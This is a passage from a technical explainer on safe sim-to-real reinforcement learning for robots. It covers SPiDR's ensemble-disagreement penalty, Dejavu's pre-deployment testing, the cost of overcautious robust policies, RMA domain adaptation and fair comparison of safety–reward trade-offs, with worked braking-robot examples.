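Suppose the braking robot is moving at 3.43 m/s and brakes as hard as it can for a tenth of a second. Simulators with friction coefficients of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 predict final speeds between 3.14 and 2.55 m/s. The variance of the four speeds is 0.048 and the variance of the four positions is 0.0001, so nearly all of the penalty comes from speed. With $\lambda=5$, the penalty for this step is 0.24. The penalty depends on the choice of units, since measuring position in centimetres would multiply its variance by 10,000.

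If the robot brakes at less than 2.94 m/s², it moves the same way on all four floors, so SPiDR adds no penalty. SPiDR therefore favors braking early and gently, which works on every training floor.

### The guarantee and its conditions

The idea behind SPiDR is to take the allowance for model error from the earlier bound on real cost and charge it during training, one step at a time. The exact penalty would be

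$$b(s,a)=\gamma\,L_C\,\max_{\xi} D_W(p_\xi,p_{\text{real}})(s,a),$$

where $L_C$ is again the largest rate at which future cost changes with the state, and $D_W$ is the Wasserstein distance between simulated and real next states. With this penalty added to the cost, Theorem 4.2 of As and colleagues follows almost directly from that bound:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[\tilde C_\xi(\pi)\big]\;\le\; d.$$

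The first inequality holds for every policy, so training only has to find one that meets the penalized budget, even if it isn't the best. The theorem assumes that such a policy exists.

(The paper prints the penalty with an additional factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Summing the discounted penalty over a run already supplies this factor, so the printed penalty is ten times larger than necessary for $\gamma=0.9$. The mistake is on the safe side and doesn't affect the experiments, which use a hand-picked $\lambda$.)

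Because $b$ depends on the real robot, SPiDR uses $\lambda v$ instead. The guarantee carries over if $\lambda v$ is at least as large as $b$. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

$$\max_\xi D_W(p_\xi,p_{\text{real}})\;\le\; C_1 v+C_2\,\varepsilon+\sqrt{C_3/n}+C_4/n,$$

under three conditions:

- **The real robot resembles the mixture of simulators.** The number $\varepsilon$ limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the robot's next states and those of all the simulators pooled together. It also limits how far each simulator is from the pool. The divergence is infinite if the robot can reach a next state that no simulator can produce.
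- **The state space is bounded.**
- **The predictions are always spread out.** In every state and for every action, their average distance from their mean must be at least some constant $c_3$.

The third condition is needed because variance is a squared distance. If the predictions move ten times closer together, their variance falls by a factor of 100, so no fixed multiple of the variance can bound a distance unless the spread stays above some minimum. Gentle braking in the example above violates this condition.

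Adding simulators shrinks the last two terms of the bound but not $C_2\,\varepsilon$. Those two terms are also large when there are few simulators. With three states, eight simulators and 95% confidence, the formula in the proof makes $\sqrt{C_3/n}$ alone 2.9 times the greatest distance between any two states, which $D_W$ can never exceed. The theorem therefore can't explain why eight simulators were enough in the experiments. In their conference presentation, As and colleagues fairly call disagreement "a good heuristic".

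### The two-position example with a penalty

In the two-position example by As and colleagues, the first action leads to the costly position with probability 0.6 in every simulator, and the second with probability 0.5. In the real environment, both probabilities are 0.1 higher, so only the second action meets the budget of 5.4.

All the simulators are identical, but the penalty isn't zero because the next state is random and the predictions differ by chance. The positions are one unit apart, so with a large ensemble the variance is $0.6\times0.4=0.24$ for the first action and $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ for the second. The safe action therefore has the slightly higher penalty. Since the penalties are nearly equal, SPiDR has almost the same effect here as lowering the budget.

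If the policy takes the first action with probability $q$, its penalized cost has to satisfy

$$4.5+0.25\lambda+q\,(0.9-0.01\lambda)\le 5.4.$$

The first action earns more reward, so training chooses the largest $q$ that the budget allows. The real cost is $5.4+0.9q$.

| Weight $\lambda$ | How often the policy takes the first action | Real cost (budget 5.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 6.30 |
| 1 | 73% | 6.06 |
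| 2 | 45% | 5.81 |
| 3 | 17% | 5.56 |
| 3.6 | Never | 5.40 |
| Above 3.6 | No policy meets the penalized budget | – |

Only $\lambda=3.6$ gives a policy that is both safe and feasible. The penalty on the second action is then 0.9, which equals the exact penalty $b$.

The example is unusually strict because the only safe policy uses the whole budget on the real system. If the budget were 5.8, any weight from about 3.7 to 5.2 would work. A more general problem is that the variance contains almost no information about the error. If the simulators were wrong by 0.01 instead of 0.1, the variances would be 0.2499 and 0.25, but the right weight would be 0.36. The engineer therefore has to know how inaccurate the simulators are to choose $\lambda$.

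### When all the simulators are wrong in the same way

Robot simulators are often deterministic, so their predictions don't differ by chance. If they all make the same error, their predictions match and the penalty is zero.

The gently braking robot has this problem. At 3.43 m/s, it still overshoots on the oily floor because the simulators agree at every step, so no value of $\lambda$ makes the robot leave a margin.

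The CartpoleSwingup test by As and colleagues raises a similar question. Training randomizes only the motor gear, which scales the force a command produces, but the test also changes the pole's length. With the motor off, every training simulator predicts the same motion, although a longer pole would swing differently. SPiDR still stayed within budget.

One likely explanation is that the penalty made the policy more careful in general. In this task, As and colleagues found that disagreement grows with the size of the motor command. For any nonzero command, it is highest when the pole is nearly upright, where small differences grow quickly. A policy that avoids strong commands there may also tolerate an unexpected pole length better. The race car's training simulators all lack tyre forces, but SPiDR's policies drove more slowly, and a slower car needs less grip. In both cases, penalizing disagreement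 about one parameter may have produced a safety margin that also covered a different error. The experiments don't test this explanation, and an engineer can't count on the two errors occurring in the same states.

As and colleagues checked the size of the penalty after training. In all six simulated tasks, the average penalty was larger than the difference between the policy's cost in the test environment and in training, though only slightly larger in HumanoidWalk. This is encouraging, but the check requires the cost in the test environment, which an engineer doesn't have before deployment.

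### Ensemble size and sensitivity to the weight

As and colleagues tested ensembles of 1 to 128 simulators, doubling the size each time, on three simulated walking and running tasks. With eight or more simulators, cost stayed within budget in all three tasks, and larger ensembles had little effect on reward. With up to 32 simulators, training took only slightly longer than ordinary domain randomization because a graphics processor can run the simulators in parallel.

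The method also worked when the policy had only camera images. The program calculated disagreement from the simulator's exact state, which the policy never received. On CartpoleSwingup, the policy met the constraint in the test environment, and training took about 33 minutes instead of 30.

The choice of the weight $\lambda$ matters more than the number of simulators. As and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.95 on a cart-pole balancing task, with several widths for the range of the randomized gear parameter. A weight of 0.6 kept cost within budget at every width but lost some reward. One weight can therefore work for different ranges in the same task, but it may not work in another task. On the real race car, a weight of 45 met the constraint with good performance.

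### Comparison with a lower budget

If SPiDR only leaves a margin, an engineer could get one more simply by training with a smaller budget. A penalty that varies between states can do better when the simulators are much less reliable in some places than in others. In an invented example with a budget of 25, a delivery robot can take one of two routes:

| Route | Simulated cost | Disagreement penalty | Penalized cost | Real cost |
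|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth floor | 22 | 2 | 24 | 22 |
| Gravel | 18 | 15 | 33 | 35 |

Lowering the budget to 20 rejects the safe route and accepts the dangerous one, and lowering it below 18 rejects both. With SPiDR, the robot can take the smooth floor but not the gravel.

In a test separate from their main hardware comparison, As and colleagues tried the simpler method on the real race car, using policies trained in simulation with budgets of 7.5 and 0. These smaller budgets reduced the real cost, but only SPiDR kept the car within its constraint.

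This is evidence for SPiDR, but from only two budgets on one robot. With a budget of 0, the training algorithm never found a policy that met the constraint even in simulation, a known difficulty with such algorithms. Because training failed, we don't know how a policy with no simulated cost would have behaved on the car. A budget of 2 or 3, which the algorithm might have met, wasn't tested.

### Setting the weight on a real robot

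For their hardware experiments, As and colleagues chose $\lambda$ in three steps:

1. Measure the typical size of $v$ in simulation.
2. Choose a range of weights for which $\lambda v$ is about 1, so that the penalty is about as large as the highest cost per step.
3. Start on the real robot with the largest weight, then lower it until the real cost is close to the budget.

They argue that safety is still "zero-shot", meaning it needs no real data, because a large enough initial weight makes the first deployment safe. The later trials only improve performance.

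This argument depends on the initial weight being large enough. The first two steps can't establish that, because they compare the penalty with the cost, not with the simulators' error. To choose the weight, As and colleagues suggest using prior knowledge, such as how accurate the simulator is. An engineer with a good estimate of that accuracy may well choose a safe weight, but she won't know whether it is safe until the first run on the robot.

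The third step uses real data to choose the policy, so the final policy doesn't come from simulation alone. By design, this step also removes the margin. Suppose a policy has a real cost of 27 against a budget of 25, and cost varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5. The average of five runs will be below 25 about 19% of the time, and the engineer will accept an unsafe policy. Trying several weights gives her more chances to make this mistake. She could reduce the risk by stopping well below the budget or by testing the chosen policy again with new runs.

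If the starting weight is so large that no policy meets the penalized budget, Theorem 4.2 doesn't apply, and the training algorithm may not optimize reward at all.

### Testing one policy before deployment

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) reports this in an independent comparison on three simulated benchmarks: a running robot with a speed limit, a robot that drives to a goal past hazards, and a small grid with icy tiles. Each benchmark has a training simulator that is deliberately too optimistic and a second simulator that stands in for the real environment. Every method started from the same safe policy and ran with 20 random seeds.

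SPiDR stayed safe in all three, which is useful evidence because a different group ran it. But it needed a separately tuned weight for each environment:

| Environment | Initial weight by the rule of As and colleagues | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 7 | 0.1 |
| Driving to a goal | 0.66 | 0.1 |
| Icy grid | 120 | 5 |

On the icy grid, no policy could meet the penalized budget with a weight of 120. To find the final weights, Tangri and Calliess ran four or five values per environment on three seeds of the stand-in environment. They narrowed these to the values for which the fewest seeds ever deployed an unsafe policy, then kept the one with the highest reward. The paper lists SPiDR as using no data from the stand-in environment, but that excludes these tuning runs. For two of the environments, the values they tried included zero, so tuning this way on a real robot would mean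 deploying a policy with no disagreement penalty.

SPiDR also earned less reward than the paper's own method, Dejavu. The penalty may be only part of the reason, because SPiDR trained for fewer rounds and, in two environments, used a stronger term to keep each new policy close to the previous one.

Tangri and Calliess point out that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure, not to a particular policy on a particular robot. If the penalty covers the simulators' error, every policy that meets the penalized budget is safe, but the procedure doesn't check whether it does. Dejavu instead tests each new policy before deployment, using only recordings of a policy that is already running safely.

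The test reweights those recordings. Suppose the current policy drives fast in 20% of runs and bumps a shelf in 10% of those fast runs, but never in slow ones. If the new policy would drive fast in 40% of runs, each recorded fast run counts double, and the estimated bump rate rises from 2% to 4%. In longer tasks, each action has a ratio, its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the current one, and the weight of a cost at step $t$ is the product of these ratios for all actions up to that step. Dejavu calculates an upper confidence limit on the new policy's real cost and deploys the policy only if that limit is within budget. The limit remains valid however often the engineer checks it as data arrive. In the experiments, the method was designed to keep the chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy below 10%, over any number of updates.

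A poor simulator doesn't weaken this guarantee, but it makes good candidates rarer and the test slower. For the running robot, Dejavu used an average of 9.6 million steps in the stand-in environment, which would take about 53 hours on a real machine at 50 steps a second.

Dejavu caps the weights, but its formal guarantee assumes that they never reach the cap. They reached it in all three environments, and for the running robot the cap removed about 20% of the total weight on average. The guarantee therefore didn't strictly apply, and capping can make a new policy look safer than it is. Dejavu still met its safety target in every environment. The method also needs a safe policy to start with. If the engineer doesn't know that her first policy is safe, she has to run it on the robot to find out.

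## When robust safety becomes overly cautious behaviour

A robot that can't tell which domain it is in has to act in a way that is acceptable in all of them. In each domain, some policies stay within the cost budget and others exceed it. A policy that meets a worst-case constraint over a set of domains $\Xi$ has to be one of the allowed policies in every domain, so the engineer can choose only from the intersection:

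$$\Pi_{\text{safe}}=\bigcap_{\xi\in\Xi}\{\pi : C_\xi(\pi)\le d\}.$$

Adding a domain to $\Xi$ either shrinks this intersection or leaves it unchanged. As the ranges widen, the best reward a safe policy can earn in a given domain therefore falls or stays the same.

The braking robot must stop within 2 metres and uses a single speed for all floors. Its speed limit on a floor with friction $f$ is $v_{\max}(f)$, so to stay within the limit on every floor, it can go no faster than $v_{\max}$ for the slickest one.

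| Friction range | Highest speed that is safe on every floor | Average safe speed if the robot knew the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.9 | 3.43 m/s | 4.80 m/s |
| 0.2 to 0.9 | 2.80 m/s | 4.56 m/s |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 1.98 m/s | 4.29 m/s |

On the grippiest floor the robot could drive at 5.94 m/s. Capped at 3.43 m/s, it stops there in 0.67 metres and uses only a third of its allowed stopping distance. If the engineer lowers the bottom of the friction range to 0.1, the cap falls to 1.98 m/s, a third of what the grippiest floor allows, even if no customer has a floor that slippery.

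The intersection is never empty in this example, because a robot that stands still never overshoots. Some tasks also have a lower limit. The bicycle robot of Jenelten and colleagues hit the staircase when it jumped too slowly and flew over it when it jumped too fast. Suppose a similar robot must take off at between 4 and 5 m/s but can't measure its speed, which equals the commanded speed multiplied by an unknown motor strength. If that strength is within 10% of normal, commands between 4.44 and 4.55 m/s work for every motor. If it can differ by 20%, the weakest motor needs a command of at least 5 m/s and the strongest needs one of at most 4.17 m/s, so no command is safe for all motors and the only safe choice is not to jump.

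Ordinary randomization can also make a policy overly cautious, even without a worst-case constraint. Lee warns that a policy trained across widely different dynamics may favour actions that are safe across the whole range, and therefore behave conservatively even on the nominal robot.

### What caution cost in experiments

In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) trained walking policies for TOCABI, a humanoid 1.8 metres tall weighing about 100 kilograms. They compared three sets of randomization ranges by training in one simulator and testing in another with normal parameter values. The robot had to walk forwards at 0.8 m/s, the highest speed commanded in training. The error in the table is the root mean square difference between commanded and actual speed.

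| Ranges | Link mass, relative to normal | Motor torque constant | Delay | Forward speed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.8 to 1.2 | ±10% | 0 to 5 ms | 0.345 m/s |
| Tuned | 0.6 to 1.4 | ±20% | 0 to 10 ms | 0.201 m/s |
| Wide | 0.4 to 1.6 | ±30% | 0 to 15 ms | 0.265 m/s |

The wide ranges raised the error by 32% over the tuned ones, an increase that Cha and colleagues attribute to conservative behaviour. The narrow ranges raised it by 71%, so too little variety did more harm here than too much. Sideways and turning speeds hardly changed.

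The tuned ranges were bound to look good, because the researchers had adjusted them to balance robustness against accuracy. The error also doesn't show whether the robot was walking too carefully or simply walking badly. Wide ranges leave less training experience near the normal robot, which could produce the same number. (A separate test in the paper is hard to reconcile with the table. With the same command and normal motors, the policies trained on the tuned ranges averaged only 0.42 m/s, and an average shortfall of 0.38 m/s implies an error of at least 0.38.)

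The paper's own method was more accurate and more robust than the tuned randomization. It adds random torques, which depend on the robot's state, rather than varying physical parameters. Its forward speed error was 0.134 m/s. In simulated runs with every range widened by 10% and altered ground friction, it succeeded 98.4% of the time, compared with 89.5% for domain randomization. One possible reason is that half of its training environments had no added torques, so the policy kept training on the unmodified robot. Robustness therefore doesn't reduce performance by a fixed amount. SPiDR's results on the Go1 also suggest this, since its policies met the joint-limit budget with little loss of reward.

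#### Judging a plan by its worst domain

Pessimism did worse in a study of pushing by Esteban, Li and colleagues (2026), *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization for Contact-Rich Sampling-based Predictive Control*. A simulated round pusher had to move a T-shaped block to a target position and angle. The controller had no pre-trained policy. At each step, it drew 128 candidate half-second plans and simulated each one in up to 64 models with different friction, contact properties, masses and motor response. It carried out the first action of the best-scoring plan, then planned again.

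The researchers tried scoring plans by their average, highest or lowest cost across the models. Over 20 trials, the highest-cost rule generally did worst, and its performance declined as the number of models grew. The optimistic lowest-cost rule was consistently best or close to it, and the average came in between. Poor coverage can't explain this ranking, because the "true" model in each trial came from the same distribution as the models used for planning.

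Esteban and colleagues suggest that pessimism makes good plans harder to find. Most random plans miss the block, and the few that touch it in the right place occupy a small region whose position differs slightly between models. Suppose a push works if the pusher aims within a 4-centimetre range, and that range shifts by up to 1.5 centimetres either way across the models. Then only a 1-centimetre range works in every model, while a 7-centimetre range works in at least one. If the range shifts by more than 2 centimetres either way, no aim works in all of them. The intersection argument therefore also applies to plans that achieve the task.

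Their numerical example compares a plan that costs 1, 8 and 9 in three models with a plan that costs 4 in each. The pessimistic rule and a simple average both favor the second plan, while the optimistic rule favors the first. The first plan can be the better choice when a failed push leaves the block roughly where it was and the controller can soon try again.

The costs in this study measured distance from the target, errors in the block's angle, and the pusher's speed and position. None of them was a safety limit. If the numbers in the example were collision costs and the budget was 5, the first plan would exceed the budget in two models out of three, and an optimistic rule would still accept it, even though a robot can't undo a collision with a person by trying again.

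The result is a reason to avoid pessimism about the task, but not about the constraint, and it may not hold widely. The researchers call their work "extremely preliminary" because it covers one simulated task and one planning algorithm. By contrast, Mankowitz and colleagues found in their tests that training with worst-case estimates of both reward and cost earned more reward than training with worst-case estimates of cost alone.

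### Recovering speed by identifying the domain

The intersection limits a policy only while it cannot tell the domains apart. Once its observations differ between domains, a policy with memory can act differently in each. If the braking robot could identify its floor and always respected the stopping limit, it would average 4.80 m/s over the original range instead of 3.43, which is 40% faster, with no overshoots.

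A widely used method for walking robots is Rapid Motor Adaptation, or RMA, which Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *RMA*. It works in three stages:

1. *Train with the answers.* In simulation, the policy receives the true physical conditions, such as payload, friction and motor strength. A small network compresses these 17 numbers into eight.
2. *Learn to guess the answers.* A second network, the adaptation module, learns to predict the eight numbers from the last half second of the robot's states and actions. The simulated robot walks on the module's own guesses, which are poor at first, so the module also learns from stumbles.
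3. *Deploy both networks.* On the real robot, the module updates its estimate about ten times a second, and the policy chooses an action 100 times a second using the latest estimate.

Kumar and colleagues compared RMA in simulation with an ordinary domain-randomized policy and with a policy that was given the true conditions. Those conditions changed during the runs, and the test ranges were slightly wider than the training ranges.

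| Policy | Success rate | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary randomization | 62.4% | 1.13 m |
| RMA | 73.5% | 1.34 m |
| True conditions known | 76.2% | 1.35 m |

RMA recovered about 95% of the distance and 80% of the success rate that the ordinary policy lost by not knowing its domain. The researchers describe the ordinary policy as very conservative, but it also fell earlier on average, so caution can't fully explain its shorter distance. They didn't measure a constraint cost. Ground impact, one of their physical measurements, was slightly higher with RMA (4.27 against 4.20).

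Caution is easier to see in their tests on a real Unitree A1, a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kilograms. When they switched off the adaptation module and loaded the robot with more than 8 kilograms, it rarely fell but failed to move forwards. With adaptation, it carried up to 12 kilograms with a high success rate. Each result comes from about five trials.

*DexFormer* (2026) describes variants of RMA for two-legged robots, robot arms and hands that turn objects. Some newer policies, including LocoFormer, feed the history directly into one large network instead of using a separate module. Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) say in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* that such policies need several seconds of history. Their module explicitly estimates a robot's joint ranges and trunk mass, and in simulation its estimates settled within 0.4 seconds of a sudden change.

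On a real Unitree Go2 carrying 5 kilograms, the adaptive policy succeeded in five of ten trials, and the version without adaptation succeeded in none. When the joint ranges of one front leg were cut to a tenth of normal, the adaptive policy succeeded in three of ten trials, and the other version again in none. This is a large improvement, but a robot that fails at least half the time isn't safe. The comparison also doesn't measure how much performance is lost to caution, because the policy without adaptation wasn't cautious; it acted on false information that the robot was in its normal condition.

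### Acting before the robot has identified the floor

Adaptation introduces a new risk because the robot has to move before it has the observations that identify its domain. Kumar and colleagues tested this on an oily plastic sheet, with plastic wrapped around the robot's feet. In the run they analysed, the robot's slip changed the adaptation module's estimate, and the policy then adjusted its gait. The robot crossed the sheet in 90% of runs. That is a good result if the constraint forbids only falls, but if it includes foot slips, the slip had already counted against the robot by the time it adapted.

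At 5.94 m/s, the braking robot travels 3 metres in the half second of history that RMA uses. If it drives from a floor with friction 0.9 onto one with friction 0.3 and has to brake before it notices the change, it needs 6 metres to stop. A robot that may meet the slickest floor without warning therefore has to stay at 3.43 m/s, however good its estimates are. Identification helps only if conditions last long enough for the robot to use its estimates of them, or if it can detect a change in advance, perhaps with a camera.

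If the floor stays the same for the whole run, the robot can start at 3.43 m/s and test its brakes. If it brakes at 6 m/s² without sliding, the friction coefficient is at least 0.61, so the robot can then safely speed up to 4.90 m/s.

Friction estimates also contain errors. If the robot estimates friction at 0.6 and drives at the matching limit of 4.85 m/s, but friction is really 0.5, it needs 2.4 metres to stop. To allow for an error of 0.1, it would have to use the limit for 0.5, which is 4.43 m/s. The robot still needs a speed that is safe on every floor in a range, but the range is now 0.5 to 0.7 instead of 0.3 to 0.9.

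Control theorists have developed this approach with barrier functions, which measure how far a system is from danger. In *Unmatched Control Barrier Functions* (2022), the safe set depends on the estimated parameters, and a robust version of the barrier condition must hold for every parameter value in a stated set. Sweatland and Patil (2024), in *Adaptive Deep Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions*, point out that uncertainty about the dynamics can confine a system to an "overly conservative subset of the safe set". Their controller learns the dynamics while it runs and includes a bound on its remaining model error in the safety constraint. They tested it in simulation on tasks including adaptive cruise control.

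*Safe Deep Policy Adaptation* (2023) combines RMA-style adaptation with a barrier function that filters the policy's actions, and fine-tunes with a small amount of real data. The paper claims safety guarantees that RMA lacks. Such guarantees require a sound bound on the model's error.

Learned estimators don't necessarily indicate how reliable their estimates are. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) criticizes RMA and its variants for learning correlations between the robot's history and hidden parameters without learning a predictive model of the dynamics. On a floor unlike any in training, RMA's adaptation module still outputs eight numbers, and the policy can't detect that they are a poor estimate.

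### Continued learning under a constraint

RMA updates its estimate of the domain after deployment but keeps the policy's weights fixed. Josifovski and colleagues instead kept training the policy on a real KUKA arm, under the joint-limit constraint described earlier. In the first task, the policy controlled two joints, one limited to 150 degrees either way and the other to 80.

Like CRPO, their training algorithm lowers cost when the policy exceeds its cost limit and otherwise raises reward. In simulation, the limit was an average cost of 0.12 per time step. When the cost is within 0.03 of that limit, the algorithm instead combines the two update directions and removes the parts that conflict.

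On the real arm, they cut the limit to a tenth, or 0.012, and added *elastic weight consolidation*, a penalty for changing weights that mattered to the randomized policy. The penalized loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\rho)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\rho)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\rho_i-\tilde\rho_i)^2.$$

Here $\tilde\rho_i$ is a weight at the end of simulated training, $\rho_i$ is its current value, and $F_i$ measures how strongly the weight affected the policy's actions in simulation. The constant $\lambda$, which they set to 1, controls how much the policy may change. The aim is to adapt to the real arm without forgetting how to handle other conditions.

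The arm practised on four targets in turn, with ten updates of ten episodes for each. That comes to 400 episodes of at most ten seconds, or a little over an hour of movement per training seed. The researchers used five seeds and compared learning with and without the safety cost:

- **Reward alone.** Reward improved slightly, but the arm learned to speed up, overshot its targets and hit the joint limits. It didn't recover from this during the experiment.
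- **Reward and safety, without the weight penalty.** Average cost stayed within the original limit and moved towards the stricter one. The policy adapted quickly to each target but did worse on the others.
- **Reward and safety, with the weight penalty.** Cost was again under control. The policy adapted more slowly but kept its performance on the other targets. Only this version improved the sum of reward and safety over all four targets compared with the original policy.

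Adaptation made the arm safer here mainly by making it more cautious. It approached targets more slowly, or stayed away from one that lay close to the second joint's limit, which reduced its reward. The original policy had hit joint limits at some targets, so this caution was justified. Learning on the real robot can correct a policy that is too cautious or one that moves too fast.

The results were better on a second task, grasping a 5-centimetre box on a stand without collisions. The original policy grasped the box in 20% of real tests and the adapted one in 60%, while the average collision penalty fell to zero. In the realistic simulation, success rose from 20% to 40%. The results cover five seeds, so if each had one real test, the real-world increase was from one success to three and could easily be chance. The policy also trained with the box in only one position.

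The method assumes that the real arm stays within the original randomization ranges, and Josifovski and colleagues say it can't yet detect when the arm leaves them. The constraint limits only the average cost, so the arm may still hit a joint limit while it learns.

### Comparing cautious and fast policies

Comparing policies only by violations favours the most timid one, while comparing them only by reward favours the most reckless. A fairer comparison tests every policy on the same domains and plots the share of domains over budget against average reward. Lee recommends testing nominal performance as well as performance under parameter settings, sensor conditions and delays that training didn't include.

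For the braking robot on floors with friction from 0.3 to 0.9, the points on such a plot would be:

| Policy | Average speed | Floors on which it overshoots |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 m/s | 0% |
| One speed, safe down to friction 0.1 | 1.98 m/s | 0% |
| One speed, safe down to friction 0.3 | 3.43 m/s | 0% |
| One speed, averaged constraint | 3.76 m/s | 10% |
| Identifies the floor, worst-case constraint | 4.80 m/s | 0% |
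| Identifies the floor, averaged constraint | 5.04 m/s | 10% |

The last two rows ignore the time needed to identify the floor. Even so, loosening the constraint adds only 0.33 m/s to the single-speed robot's speed, while identifying the floor adds 1.37 m/s without any overshoots. An engineer who finds a worst-case policy too slow should therefore consider better sensing or memory before relaxing the constraint.

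Comparing methods by one result each can mislead, because most methods have a setting that trades reward for safety, such as a cost budget or a penalty weight. If method A is faster and method B is safer, A might beat B on both counts with a slightly smaller cost budget. Training each method at several settings gives a curve of reward against violation rate, which lets the designer compare rewards at the same violation rate.

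The plot should include a motionless robot as a reference point for a policy that is safe but useless. Training can produce such a policy. Kumar and colleagues found that their walking robot learned to stay in place if training applied the full penalties on joint movement from the start, so they began with very small penalties and raised them gradually. A benchmark that ranks methods by violation rate alone would put this policy in a tie for first place. One remedy is to report the share of runs that complete the task and stay within the safety limit, which is zero for a motionless robot. Li and colleagues do something similar on the Go2, where they count a trial as a failure if the robot falls or any joint turns faster than 15 radians per second.

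Total cost can also be misleading when a run ends early. A robot that crashes in the first second may have a low total because it had little time to accumulate cost. In the reaching task of Josifovski and colleagues, the arm loses reward at every step in proportion to its distance from the target, and hitting a joint limit ends the run and those losses. The penalty for hitting the limit is the remaining distance times the remaining time, which is exactly what the arm would have lost by staying where it was until the end.
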